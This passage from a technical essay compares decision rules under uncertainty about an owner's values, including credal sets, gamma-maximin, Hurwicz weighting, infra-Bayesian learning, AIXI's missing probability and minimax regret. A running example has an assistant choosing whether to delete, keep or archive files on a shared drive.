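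This explains why doubling B's payoffs on the shared drive switched the choice from Delete to Keep. It had the same effect as lowering the probability of space from 0.6 to 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.4 × 2), or about 0.43, although nobody had learned anything new about the owner. If the assistant knows only that the factor lies between 1 and 2, its single prior of 0.6 acts like an interval from 0.43 to 0.6, and the choice between Delete and Keep changes when the factor passes 1.5. (Adding a constant to every payoff under B doesn't affect comparisons of expected value, but it can change what gamma-maximin chooses.)

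More data about each kind of owner wouldn't determine the factor. Skalse and colleagues proved that even with a complete record of someone's preferences between gambles, the reward could be multiplied by any positive number and still fit the record. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* recovers a scale by also using judgments of how likely a response's value is to exceed each of two fixed thresholds. For the drive, this would give a common unit only if owners who want space and owners who want records meant the same thing by the thresholds.

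A precise Bayesian could put a probability distribution over the factor and average over it. Suppose the factor is equally likely to be anywhere from 1 to 2. If A's units stay fixed and B's payoffs vary, the average factor is 1.5, and Delete and Keep tie at 6. If B's units stay fixed, A's payoffs are divided by the factor, and the average of one divided by the factor is about 0.69. Delete is then better, at 4.2 to Keep's 4. The two calculations use the same distribution over the factor and differ only in which unit is held fixed, a choice that seems to have nothing to do with the owner. The interval from 0.43 to 0.6 is the same whichever unit is fixed.

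This seems to me the best of the arguments specific to values, but if nothing restricts the factor, the equivalent probability can be anything between 0 and 1, and the assistant's evidence about how common each kind of owner is becomes useless. Someone still has to set bounds on the factor, for example by judging that a fully satisfied space-saver gains at least half as much as a fully satisfied record-keeper, but no more than the record-keeper does.

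### When evidence supports no best guess

A more general argument, which applies to facts as well as values, is that a probability should reflect evidence, and evidence is sometimes too thin or too conflicting to support an exact one. An assistant that knows nothing about its owner might give each of two specifications a probability of 0.5 because it has no reason to favour either. But that number depends on how it lists the specifications. If it divides record-keeping owners into those who keep records for staff and those who keep them for auditors, and treats all three specifications alike, the probability of space falls to 1/3.

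Spreading probability evenly over all possible rewards has the same problem. Suppose an assistant can delete a file at once, or open it and then either keep or archive it. The rewards for deleting, keeping and archiving are each equally likely to be anything from −1 to 1. Each option is best with probability 1/3, so opening the file is right with probability 2/3 before the assistant has any evidence. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, proved that a uniform prior over rewards can favour some policies in this way. They proposed a prior that gives every policy equal weight. In the example, two of the four policies start by deleting, so deleting at once would be right with probability 1/2. But their prior has to be designed for a particular environment, and it may favour some policies in another.

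A second-level prior doesn't make up for the missing evidence. If owners of both kinds are equally likely to delete duplicates, watching them do so doesn't change the second-level distribution, and the assistant still acts on that distribution's average, a single number that no evidence supports.

None of this shows that an assistant with a credal set would make better choices. The assistant has to do something with the files, and a precise Bayesian can admit that 0.6 is a guess but still argue that acting on a guess is better than the alternatives. Assessing that reply requires looking at the rules for choosing with a credal set.

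### Building a set from judgments and counts

The most direct way to build a set of priors is to collect the judgments someone is willing to make and keep every prior that agrees with them. If a developer judges that one option has at least as high an expected value as another, that judgment is a linear constraint on the probabilities. In the shared drive example, judging that deleting is at least as good as a certain payoff of 3 means that $10p \ge 3$. Judging the same about keeping means that $10(1-p) \ge 3$. Together, these constraints limit $p$ to the interval from 0.3 to 0.7. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026) describes the general relationship, in which a credal set determines which gambles have a worst-case expected gain of at least zero, and those gambles in turn determine the set.

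The developer can also rank the specifications by how likely they are. Suppose there is a third, C, for owners who care most about privacy, and the developer thinks that A is at least as likely as B, that B is at least as likely as C, and that C has a probability of at least 0.1. The priors that satisfy these conditions form a triangle with corners at (0.8, 0.1, 0.1), (0.45, 0.45, 0.1) and (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). If deleting is worth 10 under A, 0 under B and 4 under C, its expected values at the corners are 8.4, 4.9 and about 4.7, so its lower expectation is about 4.7 and its upper expectation is 8.4.

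A related method puts the constraints on the reward function instead of on its probability. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) turns each demonstration or comparison into a constraint and keeps the rewards that satisfy all of them. In one simulation, a learner used one demonstration and five comparisons from one person to estimate how strongly she preferred one way of driving along a road to another. The correct answer was 0.39, but the rewards that fitted the data allowed anything from −0.62 to 1.02, so the learner couldn't tell which she preferred. Guessing the midpoint, 0.2, limited the possible error to 0.82, whereas picking any reward that fitted could have led to an error of about 1.64. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) uses similar constraints and measures the remaining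 ambiguity by the volume of the region they leave. These methods produce a set of rewards without probabilities. For calculating upper and lower expectations, this is equivalent to using the widest credal set that fits the constraints.

Contamination starts from a single prior $p_0$ that someone regards as roughly right. The set contains every mixture

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,p_0 + \varepsilon\, r,$$

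where $r$ can be any distribution over the specifications and $\varepsilon$ measures the doubt about the base prior. With a base probability of 0.6 and $\varepsilon = 0.2$, the probability of A ranges from 0.48 to 0.68. The lower expectation is easy to calculate, because the worst $r$ puts everything on the specification where the option does worst. For Delete, it is 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 0 = 4.8. A base of 0.5 with $\varepsilon = 0.4$ gives the original interval from 0.3 to 0.7.

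When there are counts to learn from, a developer can use the imprecise Dirichlet model, which Walley introduced in 1996. A common precise method treats the prior as $s$ imaginary observations, divided among the specifications in some fixed proportion, and adds them to the real ones. Walley's model keeps every possible division. If $n_i$ of the $n$ owners asked so far had specification $i$, the probability that the next one has it ranges from

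$$\frac{n_i}{n+s} \quad \text{to} \quad \frac{n_i+s}{n+s}.$$

The lower end comes from assigning all the imaginary observations to specifications other than $i$, and the upper end from assigning them all to $i$. Each way of dividing the observations is a second-level prior over how common the specifications are, so the model is a set of these priors.

| Owners asked | Owners who wanted space | Interval with *s* = 1 | Interval with *s* = 2 |
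|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| 10 | 6 | 0.55 to 0.64 | 0.50 to 0.67 |
| 100 | 60 | 0.59 to 0.60 | 0.59 to 0.61 |

The model assumes that anyone can see which category an observation belongs to, as with the colour of a marble. Applying it to values requires owners who can say what they want, because their behaviour may not reveal it. The model also doesn't fix the units of the payoffs. If 6 of 10 owners wanted space and $s$ is 2, allowing B's payoffs to be scaled by any factor from 1 to 2 widens the interval from 0.50–0.67 to 0.33–0.67.

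### Asking an expert

If there are no counts, the developer might ask someone who knows the owners, such as an office's support staff. For exact probabilities, a proper scoring rule is a standard way to encourage honest answers. It pays experts based on their forecast and the outcome, so that an honest forecast earns the most on average. Under a quadratic rule, an expert who believes 0.6 but reports 0.5 expects to earn 0.01 less than by reporting 0.6, which is the square of the difference between the two.

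It is harder to pay an expert for honesty when their opinion is a range, such as "between 0.3 and 0.7", than when it is a single probability. *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* (Singh, Chau and Muandet, 2025) examines rules under which an honest report has at least as high an expected payment as any other, according to every distribution in the expert's set. It proves that the only such rules pay the same for every report, which gives the expert no reason to be honest. The difficulty is that one report may pay better if the probability is 0.3 and another if it is 0.7, so the expert needs a way to choose between reports, just as the assistant needs a way to choose between options.

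Singh and colleagues therefore have the decision-maker tell the expert how it will act on a set, and pay the expert a share of what the decision earns. A single announced method isn't enough, because if the decision-maker always uses the midpoint, "0.3 to 0.7" and "0.4 to 0.6" lead to the same action and the same payment. The decision-maker instead draws the method at random after the expert has reported. For an interval, it could draw a weight $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 and act on the probability a fraction $\lambda$ of the way from the lower end to the upper end. The expert knows how $\lambda$ will be drawn but not its value.

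Suppose the decision earns a quadratic score, and an expert who believes 0.3 to 0.7 reports 0.4 to 0.6. If $\lambda$ is 0, the decision-maker acts on 0.4 where the expert would have used 0.3, and the expected loss is 0.01. If $\lambda$ is 0.5, there is no loss. If every $\lambda$ is equally likely, the average loss is about 0.003, and only an honest report reduces it to zero. This reasoning assumes that experts apply the same $\lambda$ to their own beliefs, which someone who has no single probability might not accept.

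Singh and colleagues proved their results for forecasts of events, and the method doesn't carry over easily to values. The payment depends on an observed outcome, such as whether it rains tomorrow, and nobody observes the correct value specification. A developer could score the expert on what owners say when asked, but this elicits beliefs about answers, which can differ from beliefs about values. The method also requires a decision that responds to small changes in probability. In the shared drive example, Delete is best at both 0.6 and 0.7, so an expert paid a share of the owner's benefit would earn the same for either report.

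### Arbitrary edges and missing specifications

Each of these methods requires a number that the evidence doesn't supply. The imprecise Dirichlet model needs a value for $s$, which can affect whether two actions are comparable. If 6 of 10 owners want space, Delete is better than Keep under every prior in the set when $s = 1$. At $s = 2$, the two tie at the lower end of the interval. At $s = 3$, the interval runs from 0.46 to 0.69 and the two are incomparable.

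Sets of rewards have the same problem in a more extreme form. Multiplying a reward by a positive number doesn't change the behaviour it explains, so the set of rewards that fit the data is unbounded, and any policy's worst-case shortfall can be infinite. Lazzati and Metelli, in their work on reward centroids, note that researchers therefore limit rewards to some range, usually −1 to 1, and that the bias this introduces is unclear. Partly for this reason, they prefer to average over rewards. But averaging needs a limit too, and they had already shown that the usual uniform average is biased.

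Defenders of credal sets can reply that errors at the edges of a set do less damage than errors in a single prior. A small change to a single prior can switch the assistant from deleting the files to keeping them. Under maximality, moving the lower edge of an interval from 0.51 to 0.49 only switches it from deleting to treating both options as permissible, so it can still ask the owner. Moving the edge from 0.3 to 0.29 changes nothing. The reply is weaker for gamma-maximin, which picks a single option based on the edges. If the upper edge is 0.7, raising the lower edge from 0.44 to 0.46 switches its choice from Archive to Delete.

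A set that leaves out the correct specification is a more serious problem. The guarantee in Lazzati and Metelli's robust method depends on the assumption that the true reward satisfies all the constraints. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* describes a similar assumption under the robust Bayesian reading of credal sets, that the true distribution is in the set. Suppose the owner of the drive is under a court order to preserve everything, and deletion would be worth −100. If the developer listed only A and B, every prior in the set assigns this possibility zero probability. Widening the interval to run from 0 to 1 doesn't help, and neither does contamination that only moves probability among the listed specifications. A single prior over A and B fails in the same way, but it would not be presented as a worst-case guarantee.

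A developer can also exclude the truth by trusting the data too much. If the owner once deleted a file by mistake, a constraint that treats the deletion as the best choice may rule out the correct reward. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that people's demonstrations rarely fit the models that learning algorithms assume. One remedy is to require only that the owner's behaviour was within some distance of the best. A larger distance makes the constraint less likely to exclude the truth, but it leaves a wider set, which gives less guidance about what to do.

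The developer could add a specification for "something else" and give it a probability of up to 0.1. The assistant then needs a worst-case value for each option under a specification that nobody has described. If the worst case for deletion is −100, its lower expectation falls from 3 to 0.9 × 3 − 0.1 × 100 = −7.3. If the worst case is −10, it falls only to 1.7. The protection depends mostly on this worst-case value, which the developer has to choose without evidence.

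## Choosing by the worst expected value

Gamma-maximin scores each option by its lowest expected value over the credal set, then picks the option with the highest score:

$$a^* = \arg\max_a \; \min_{p \in \mathcal{P}} E_p(a).$$

On the shared drive, with $p$ between 0.3 and 0.7, Delete and Keep each score 3 and Archive scores 4.5, so the assistant archives the files. If it can randomize, it does better by tossing a fair coin to choose between Delete and Keep, which scores 5. Any other mix of the two scores less (deleting with probability 0.6 scores 4.6). A precise Bayesian never gains by randomizing, because some definite option is always at least as good. Kosoy points out that with a credal set, a random choice can have a better worst expected value than any definite option.

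Troffaes suggests thinking of the rule as a game against nature, which picks the distribution that hurts the agent most. The mathematics is that of a two-player game in which one side's gain is the other's loss, though the assistant has no real opponent. By the minimax theorem for such games, the highest expected value the assistant can guarantee equals the lowest to which nature can limit it, which here is 5, at $p = 0.5$. The coin toss is therefore also among the best options under that prior. An assistant that can't randomize still archives, although Archive isn't the best option under any prior.

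### Reasons for pessimism

The economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler derived the rule from axioms in 1989. Their agent ranks acts, each of which leads to a lottery over outcomes in each possible state of the world. Bayesians also accept most of the axioms, including that the ranking is complete and consistent, that small changes in probability don't make it jump, and that an act that is at least as good in every state is at least as good overall.

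The Bayesian independence axiom requires an agent that prefers $f$ to $g$ to keep that preference when a coin toss might replace either act with some third act $h$. Gilboa and Schmeidler required this only when $h$ is equally good in every state. They added an axiom of uncertainty aversion, under which a mixture of two equally good acts is at least as good as either. They proved that an agent satisfies these axioms only if it ranks acts by their lowest expected utility over some closed convex set of priors. Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, describe the axioms behind the rule as natural.

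In the drive example, Delete and Keep both score 3, but an even mix of them scores 5, which the weaker axiom allows. Full independence would rule this out, since swapping half of Keep for something equally good should make no difference. The dispute is over whether the mix deserves a higher score, and Gilboa and Schmeidler's axioms don't settle it. They permit pessimism but don't require it, because a precise Bayesian satisfies all of them with a set that contains one prior.

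The rule also fits the choices that Ellsberg described. Kosoy calculates that if the share of red balls in an urn is between 30% and 70%, a $100 bet on red is worth $30 to a gamma-maximin agent, and so is a bet on black. If the urn were known to be half red, each bet would be worth $50.

All of this concerns unknown facts, where it is easy to find an act that is equally good whatever colour comes up, such as receiving ten dollars. Such acts are harder to identify when the states are value specifications. An archived drive is the same outcome under A and B, but it is equally good under both only if someone has already decided how to compare the two scales.

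The safety argument is more direct. Suppose deletion is worth −30 to an owner who wants the records, and the developer's best guess for $p$ is 0.9, though the evidence allows anything from 0.6 to 0.95. At 0.9, Delete has an expected value of 6, so a precise Bayesian prefers it to Archive, which is worth 4.5. But if $p$ is 0.6, Delete is worth −6. Under gamma-maximin, the agent archives, which gives up at most 3.5 (if $p$ is 0.95) and could gain up to 10.5 (if $p$ is 0.6). *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that the agent's objective becomes a lower bound on its performance instead of a prediction of its average performance.

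High stakes alone don't make this argument work, because a precise Bayesian with a prior of 0.6 would also count the −30 and refuse to delete. Gamma-maximin protects against a bad prior. It guarantees only a minimum expected value, so a particular case can still end terribly. An assistant that tosses a coin on the original drive guarantees an expected value of 5, but if the owner needs the records, it has an even chance of destroying them. A developer who finds that unacceptable has a reason to forbid the coin and accept 4.5.

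### Too much caution

Suppose that tidying a drive is worth 4.5 to most owners, but −50 to an owner whose software depends on where the files are now. Leaving the drive alone is worth 0 to everyone. If the evidence shows only that between 0 and 10% of owners have such software, the worst expected value of tidying is 0.9 × 4.5 − 0.1 × 50 = −0.95, so the assistant leaves every drive alone. If the true rate is 1%, leaving a thousand drives alone forgoes nearly 4,000 units of value.

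The assistant would start work if the developer lowered the upper bound from 10% to 8%. Its choice is also easy to misread, because gamma-maximin usually returns a single answer. Troffaes observes that it does so even under complete ignorance, so a firm recommendation may rest on little evidence. He thinks the rule is appropriate for someone who wants only the most pessimistic solution and doesn't mind disregarding other reasonable ones.

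A common way to soften the rule comes from the economist Leonid Hurwicz, who proposed around 1950 to weigh an option's worst case against its best. Applied to credal sets, the agent maximizes

$$\alpha\, \underline{E}(a) + (1-\alpha)\, \overline{E}(a),$$

where $\alpha$ runs from 0 (pure optimism, or gamma-maximax) to 1 (gamma-maximin). On the shared drive without a coin, Delete and Keep each score $7 - 4\alpha$, and Archive scores 4.5 whatever $\alpha$ is, so the assistant archives only if $\alpha$ is above 0.625. With two specifications and $\alpha = 0.5$, the Hurwicz score is exactly the expected value at the midpoint of the interval. An evenly balanced agent is then simply a precise Bayesian with a prior of 0.5, and the credal set has stopped doing any work.

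Contamination allows a different compromise, between an expected value and a worst payoff. With a base prior of 0.6 and a share $\varepsilon$ of doubt, the lower expectation of Delete is $6(1-\varepsilon)$. The assistant deletes if $\varepsilon$ is below 0.25 and archives if it is above. This version seems easier to defend than Hurwicz's, which offers no comparable way to find the right amount of optimism. Here $\varepsilon$ measures how much the developer distrusts the base prior, and the developer could use a track record of past guesses to help set it.

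### Infra-Bayesianism

The most ambitious use of gamma-maximin in AI theory is infra-Bayesianism, a programme that Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel began publishing in 2020. It addresses a gap in the usual guarantees for Bayesian learning, which assume that one of the agent's hypotheses describes the environment exactly. Kosoy and Pathak explain why this assumption tends to fail when learners face each other. Alice and Bob play a game, and each assumes the other's strategy belongs to a certain class. A strategy that does well against everything in the class may lie outside it. If Bob plays such a strategy, Alice has no hypothesis that describes it.

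An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can be partial, fixing some features of the environment and covering the rest with a credal set. Kosoy gives the example of a program that sets the traffic lights in a small city. The residents of one neighbourhood make a steady total number of trips to the beach and the cinema, but the split between the two depends on the weather, the films showing and perhaps the lights themselves. A hypothesis can fix the expected total and leave the split open. The program learns the total over time and picks the light timings that give the best guaranteed result whatever the split.

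The framework distinguishes two kinds of uncertainty, which Aryal and colleagues call classical and Knightian (after the economist Frank Knight). Suppose the assistant has two candidate priors for the drive, 0.3 and 0.7. A classical mixture averages them, and equal weights give a single prior of 0.5. A Knightian mixture keeps both priors without weighting them and scores each option by the lower of its two expected values. This gives the same lower expectations as keeping every prior from 0.3 to 0.7. An agent can nest the two kinds of mixture in any order.

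Credal sets are enough up to this point, but not when the agent has to stick to a plan. Suppose the assistant decides to delete on heads and keep on tails, and the coin lands heads. If it applies gamma-maximin again, Delete scores 3 and Archive scores 4.5, so it abandons the plan and archives. The same happens after tails. Such an assistant can never secure the score of 5 that made the coin toss attractive.

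To prevent this, infra-Bayesianism replaces each distribution $\mu$ with an *a-measure*, which has a scale $\lambda$ and an offset $b$ as well, and which values a payoff $f$ at

$$\lambda\, \mathbb{E}_\mu[f] + b.$$

When an observation rules out a branch, the update moves the value that the plan would have earned in that branch into the offset. For the drive, the tails branch was worth $\tfrac{1}{2} \cdot 10(1-p) = 5(1-p)$. After heads, deleting scores $\tfrac{1}{2} \cdot 10p + 5(1-p)$, which is 5 for every $p$. Archiving scores $\tfrac{1}{2} \cdot 4.5 + 5(1-p)$, which is only 3.75 at $p = 0.7$. The assistant therefore goes through with the deletion. The drawback of this consistency is that the decision depends on what would have happened after tails, even though the assistant has observed heads.

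Aryal and colleagues built what they describe as the first working reinforcement learner of this kind, for problems with finitely many outcomes and no changing state. Their program stores only the corner points of the agent's belief, and it behaves like an ordinary Bayesian learner when all the uncertainty is classical. They report that it had lower worst-case regret (shortfall from the best achievable reward) than classical agents in an environment with Knightian uncertainty. This result is a proof of concept on small problems, and it uses a worst-case measure close to the one the agent optimizes.

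### Learning with a known reward function

The theoretical results go further. In Kosoy's model, the imprecise bandit, each action (or "arm") has a credal set from which an adversary picks the distribution of outcomes. The agent sees the outcome of every round. It knows a list of hypotheses about which credal sets go with which arms, but not which hypothesis is true. Kosoy measures the agent's regret over $N$ rounds as

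$$N \max_x \min_{P \in H(x)} \mathbb{E}_P[r] \;-\; \text{the expected total reward},$$

where $H(x)$ is the true credal set for arm $x$, $r$ is the reward, and the adversary does its worst. The comparison is with someone who knows the true hypothesis and plays gamma-maximin in every round. This is a modest standard. If the adversary turns out to be kind, an agent can satisfy it and still earn much less than it might have.

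Kosoy's algorithm keeps a set of hypotheses that the evidence hasn't excluded. It optimistically picks the one with the highest guaranteed reward, which is calculated by assuming the worst case within each hypothesis, and plays that hypothesis's best arm until the results allow it to shrink the set substantially. The agent loses nothing by this choice unless the guarantee was wrong, in which case it learns something. For a family of problems with linear structure, Kosoy proved that regret over $N$ rounds grows roughly as $\sqrt{N}$. A hundred times as many rounds therefore produces about ten times the total regret, so the average shortfall per round falls to about a tenth. Regret grows only as $\log N$ if every hypothesis that recommends a wrong arm makes a prediction for that arm that differs from the truth by at least some fixed amount.

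Each hypothesis has to constrain the average outcome by equations, and this linear structure matters for regret. Kosoy constructed a family of problems that approach inequality constraints, such as "this quantity is at least 0.4", and showed that their regret can grow like $N^{(D-3)/(D-1)}$ in $D$ dimensions. With $D = 21$, regret can grow like $N^{0.9}$, which is so close to linear that the agent barely learns.

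These results left open how much computation the learner needs. Kosoy and Pathak showed that an algorithm can achieve roughly $\sqrt{T}$ regret over $T$ rounds in polynomial time in a special case where rewards are linear and the arms and outcomes fill a ball. They also showed that several slight generalizations of this case are NP-hard, so efficient algorithms for them almost certainly don't exist. Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, extend imprecise beliefs to decision processes whose state changes. In one class of these processes, a hypothesis contains a prediction about only one recommended action in each state.

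In all this work the agent knows the reward function and is unsure about the environment, which is the reverse of the assistant's position. For a single decision, we can remove this difference by treating the value specification as part of the state. The state is then either A, "the owner wants space", or B, "the owner wants records", and there is one known reward function, with $r(\text{Delete}, A) = 10$, $r(\text{Delete}, B) = 0$ and so on. If the payoffs are on a common scale, gamma-maximin applies to the unknown values exactly as it would to an unknown fact.

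This device fails over many rounds because the regret bounds assume that the agent observes each outcome and can work out its reward. If the outcome includes the specification, the assistant learns what the owner wants after the first drive. Otherwise, it sees which files are gone but never sees a reward. Suppose it tidies one drive after another for an owner who never comments. Whatever it does, its observations are the same under A and B. If it deletes a fraction $w$ of the time, it falls short of the best choice by an average of $10(1-w)$ per drive under A and $10w$ under B. Under one of them, it therefore loses an average of at least 5 per drive, however many drives it tidies. Over a hundred drives, that is a loss of at least 500.

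The developer could instead put both specifications inside one hypothesis, as a single credal set. The benchmark is then the gamma-maximin value of 5 per drive, and an assistant that tosses a coin every time has zero regret, even though it has learned nothing about its owner after a hundred drives. Its regret is low because the benchmark is easy to meet, so low regret isn't evidence that the assistant serves the owner well. In partial monitoring models, a learner sees a signal that may not reveal its reward. But as Kosoy and Pathak note, those models compare the learner with the best action for the true environment or the best action in hindsight, so the robust-bandit guarantees don't transfer to them.

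### Missing probability in AIXI

Credal sets arise in AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of a general agent. AIXI predicts its future with a weighted mixture of all the environments that a program can simulate, giving simpler ones more weight, and chooses the actions with the highest expected total reward. Some of these programs stop producing output partway through, and no algorithm can filter them all out. The probabilities AIXI gives the possible next observations can therefore add up to less than 1.

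The missing probability is usually read as the chance that the agent dies and gets no further reward. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, argue that reading it as total ignorance about what happens next is just as natural. On their reading, the defective probabilities define a credal set, which contains every proper distribution that gives each event at least the probability AIXI gave it. They evaluate a policy with the Choquet integral, which here equals the policy's lowest expected utility over that set. An agent that maximizes this value follows gamma-maximin.

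The two readings can recommend different actions. In one of their examples, action 1 always pays 1, while action 2 has a 50% chance each time of ending the interaction and otherwise pays 2. Rewards count for half at the first step, a quarter at the second and so on. Always taking action 1 is worth 1. If termination is death, always taking action 2 is worth 2/3, so the agent should choose action 1. If termination is ignorance, the worst that can follow is the lowest possible reward, which is 1, from that step on. This raises the value of always taking action 2 to 4/3, so the agent should choose action 2. The readings agree if 0 is among the possible rewards and none are negative, because the worst continuation then pays nothing, as death does. Adding 0 to the list of possible rewards, even if no action ever pays it, therefore lowers the value of action 2 back to 2/3.

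Wyeth and Hutter's approach works for a broad class of utility functions, and under suitable conditions an algorithm can approximate a policy's value from below. The approach deals with ignorance about the environment and takes the agent's utility function as given. Wyeth and Hutter note that treating the missing probability as a credal set does not by itself justify assuming the worst, and they suggest that there might be a better-motivated way to redistribute it.

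### The missing zero

Suppose a developer subtracts 6 from every payoff under specification B. An owner who wants records still prefers Keep to Archive and Archive to Delete, by the same margins.

| Option | Value under A | Value under B | Lower expectation | Value under B, less 6 | New lower expectation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete | 10 | 0 | 3 | −6 | −1.2 |
| Keep | 0 | 10 | 3 | 4 | 1.2 |
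| Archive | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | −1.5 | 0.3 |

Gamma-maximin now chooses Keep instead of Archive. If the assistant can randomize, it now deletes with probability 0.2 instead of 0.5, which gives an expected value of 2 under both specifications.

For a precise Bayesian, the subtraction lowers every option's expected value by the same amount, $6(1-p)$, so their ranking stays the same. With a credal set, different options have different worst priors. Keep is at its worst when $p$ is 0.7, where the subtraction lowers its expected value by 1.8. After the subtraction, Archive is at its worst when $p$ is 0.3, where its expected value falls by 4.2. If the assistant cannot flip a coin to choose, it switches from Archive to Keep once the developer subtracts more than 3.75 from B's payoffs. If the developer instead *adds* more than 3.75, the assistant deletes the files. The assistant therefore does more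 to satisfy a specification when the payoffs under it are lower.

This makes sense for money. If a bet pays 6 dollars less whenever the ball is black, the bettor is poorer in that case, and a cautious bettor has a reason to shift some money towards black. But the subtraction from B's payoffs does not represent a change in anyone's situation. Such a subtraction can plausibly happen in practice. The potential shaping that Skalse and colleagues studied changes the total reward of every policy by the same constant, and behaviour cannot reveal that constant. Two reward-learning systems could fit the same data equally well, one producing the original numbers for B and the other the lowered ones, and a gamma-maximin assistant would act differently depending on which it received.

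The problem doesn't arise when there is one reward function. Kosoy and Pathak drop a constant from their rewards partway through a proof because it shifts every reward and the benchmark equally, and so affects neither the regret nor any choice. Adding the same constant to both A and B in the drive example wouldn't change the choice either. The problem arises when the constants differ between specifications, and nothing forces them to be the same. Hurwicz's rule has the same defect. With $\alpha = 0.7$, it picks Archive from the original table and Keep from the lowered one.

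Gamma-maximin for unknown values therefore needs a common zero, in addition to the common unit that every rule based on expected values needs. A developer could set the zero by giving the worst available option a value of 0 under each specification, but then adding an option that no one would ever choose can change the decision. With the original options, this method reproduces the original table, so the assistant archives the files. Now suppose the assistant could also scramble the records, which would free no space and would have a value of −6 under B on the original scale. Making scrambling the new zero under B adds 6 to every value there. The lower expectations become 7.2 for Delete, 6.3 for Archive, 4.8 for Keep and 0 for scrambling, so the assistant deletes the files.

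A more promising choice of zero is the outcome if the assistant does nothing. Leaving the drive untouched frees no space, so it is worth 0 under A. It might be worth 6 under B, since the records are all there but badly organized. Measured from that baseline, the payoffs are the same as the lowered ones: for an owner who wants records, reorganizing the files is an improvement of 4 and deleting them is a loss of 6. The assistant chooses Keep, whose score of 1.2 means that the owner can expect to be at least that much better off than if the assistant had done nothing. That is a sensible guarantee for an AI system with access to other people's property.

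The baseline is still a choice, and it tilts the decision towards the specification under which change could lose the most value. If a full disk is about to halt a payroll run, its owner would not regard leaving the drive untouched as neutral. Sometimes there is no obvious way to do nothing, such as when the system is already driving a car at speed. A developer who can't defend a particular baseline could instead measure how far each payoff falls short of the best one available under the same specification. Adding a constant to every payoff under that specification doesn't change these differences, which is why minimax regret doesn't need a common zero.

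## Choosing by the smallest possible regret

The regret of an option is how far its value falls short of the best value available. The minimax regret rule is to choose the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. Regan and Boutilier (2009), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, credit the rule to the statistician Leonard Savage, who suggested it without endorsing it. They apply it to unknown reward functions, so their results don't have to be adapted from a theory about unknown facts.

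### Pairwise, maximum and minimax regret

Suppose first that the assistant has only a set $\mathcal{R}$ of reward functions that might be right, with no probabilities. Let $V_r(a)$ be the value of option $a$ under reward function $r$. The *pairwise regret* of choosing $a$ over $b$ is the most by which $b$ could turn out better, and the *maximum regret* of $a$ is its largest pairwise regret:

$$PR(a,b) = \max_{r \in \mathcal{R}} \,[V_r(b) - V_r(a)], \qquad MR(a) = \max_b PR(a,b).$$

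Minimax regret chooses the option with the lowest $MR(a)$. With a credal set, expected values under each prior replace values under each reward function:

$$MR(a) = \max_{p \in \mathcal{P}} \Big[\max_b E_p(b) - E_p(a)\Big].$$

For any rival $b$, the difference $E_p(b) - E_p(a)$ is linear in the probabilities. Regret is the largest of these differences at each prior, so it is convex. The graph of a convex function never rises above the straight line between two of its points, so regret is highest at one of the extreme points of the credal set. On the shared drive, the assistant therefore needs to check only two priors, 0.3 and 0.7. Archive's regret, for example, is 0.5 when $p$ is 0.5 and rises to 2.5 at both of these priors.

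| Option | Regret at *p* = 0.3 | Regret at *p* = 0.7 | Maximum regret | Maximum regret with only the list A, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete | 4 | 0 | 4 | 10 |
| Keep | 0 | 4 | 4 | 10 |
| Archive | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 5.5 |
| Even mix of Delete and Keep | 2 | 2 | 2 | 5 |

Under minimax regret, the assistant archives the files if it can't randomize and tosses a coin if it can, as it would under gamma-maximin. The two rules lead to different choices if $p$ runs from 0.4 to 0.7. Delete's maximum regret is then 2 and Archive's is 2.5, so the assistant deletes the files under minimax regret. It still archives them under gamma-maximin, because Archive's lower expectation is 4.5 and Delete's is 4.

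Another definition of regret for a credal set measures the shortfall under each specification first and then averages. Every owner of the drive has some option worth 10, so an option's expected shortfall is 10 minus its expected value, and minimizing the largest expected shortfall is the same as gamma-maximin. The definition used here is less demanding because it compares the assistant with someone who knows the right prior but still doesn't know what the owner wants. For a bare list of reward functions, the two definitions are equivalent.

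Minimax regret is often less cautious than gamma-maximin. In the earlier example of files that some software depends on, tidying a drive is worth 4.5 to most owners and −50 to at most 10% of them. Under gamma-maximin, the AI leaves every drive alone. Under minimax regret, it tidies, because leaving a drive alone could forgo as much as 4.5 in expected value, while tidying could lose at most 0.95. For Regan and Boutilier, the rule's main attraction over worst-case value is that it penalizes a policy under a reward function only if another policy would have done better under that same function.

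With only two options, though, the rule adds little to a single prior. *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) derives the minimax-regret choice between a treatment and no treatment when the size of the treatment's effect is known only to lie in some range. If the whole range is positive or the whole range is negative, the rule picks the better option. If the range includes zero, the rule randomizes or, when randomizing isn't allowed, treats if the midpoint of the range is positive. This result concerns unknown facts, but the argument uses only the difference between two values, so it also applies to value specifications with a common unit. In the tidying example, an assistant that doesn't randomize therefore behaves like a precise Bayesian who thinks that 5% of owners have the fragile software.

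### Constants and factors

In the previous section, subtracting 6 from every payoff under B switched gamma-maximin's choice from Archive to Keep. The same subtraction does not affect minimax regret. It lowers both $E_p(a)$ and $E_p(b)$ by $6(1-p)$, so their difference stays the same under every prior, and the maximum regrets are still 4, 4 and 2.5. Two reward-learning systems whose outputs differ only by such a constant would therefore lead an assistant using minimax regret to the same choice.

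Multiplying B's payoffs by a positive factor can change the choice. If they double, Keep beats Delete by 11 at $p = 0.3$ and loses by 1 at $p = 0.7$. The maximum regrets become 11 for Delete, 6.35 for Archive and 1 for Keep, so the assistant keeps the files. An assistant that can randomize now deletes with probability 1/12 instead of 1/2. Without randomization, any factor above about 1.22 switches the choice from Archive to Keep.

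### Unknown rewards over many steps

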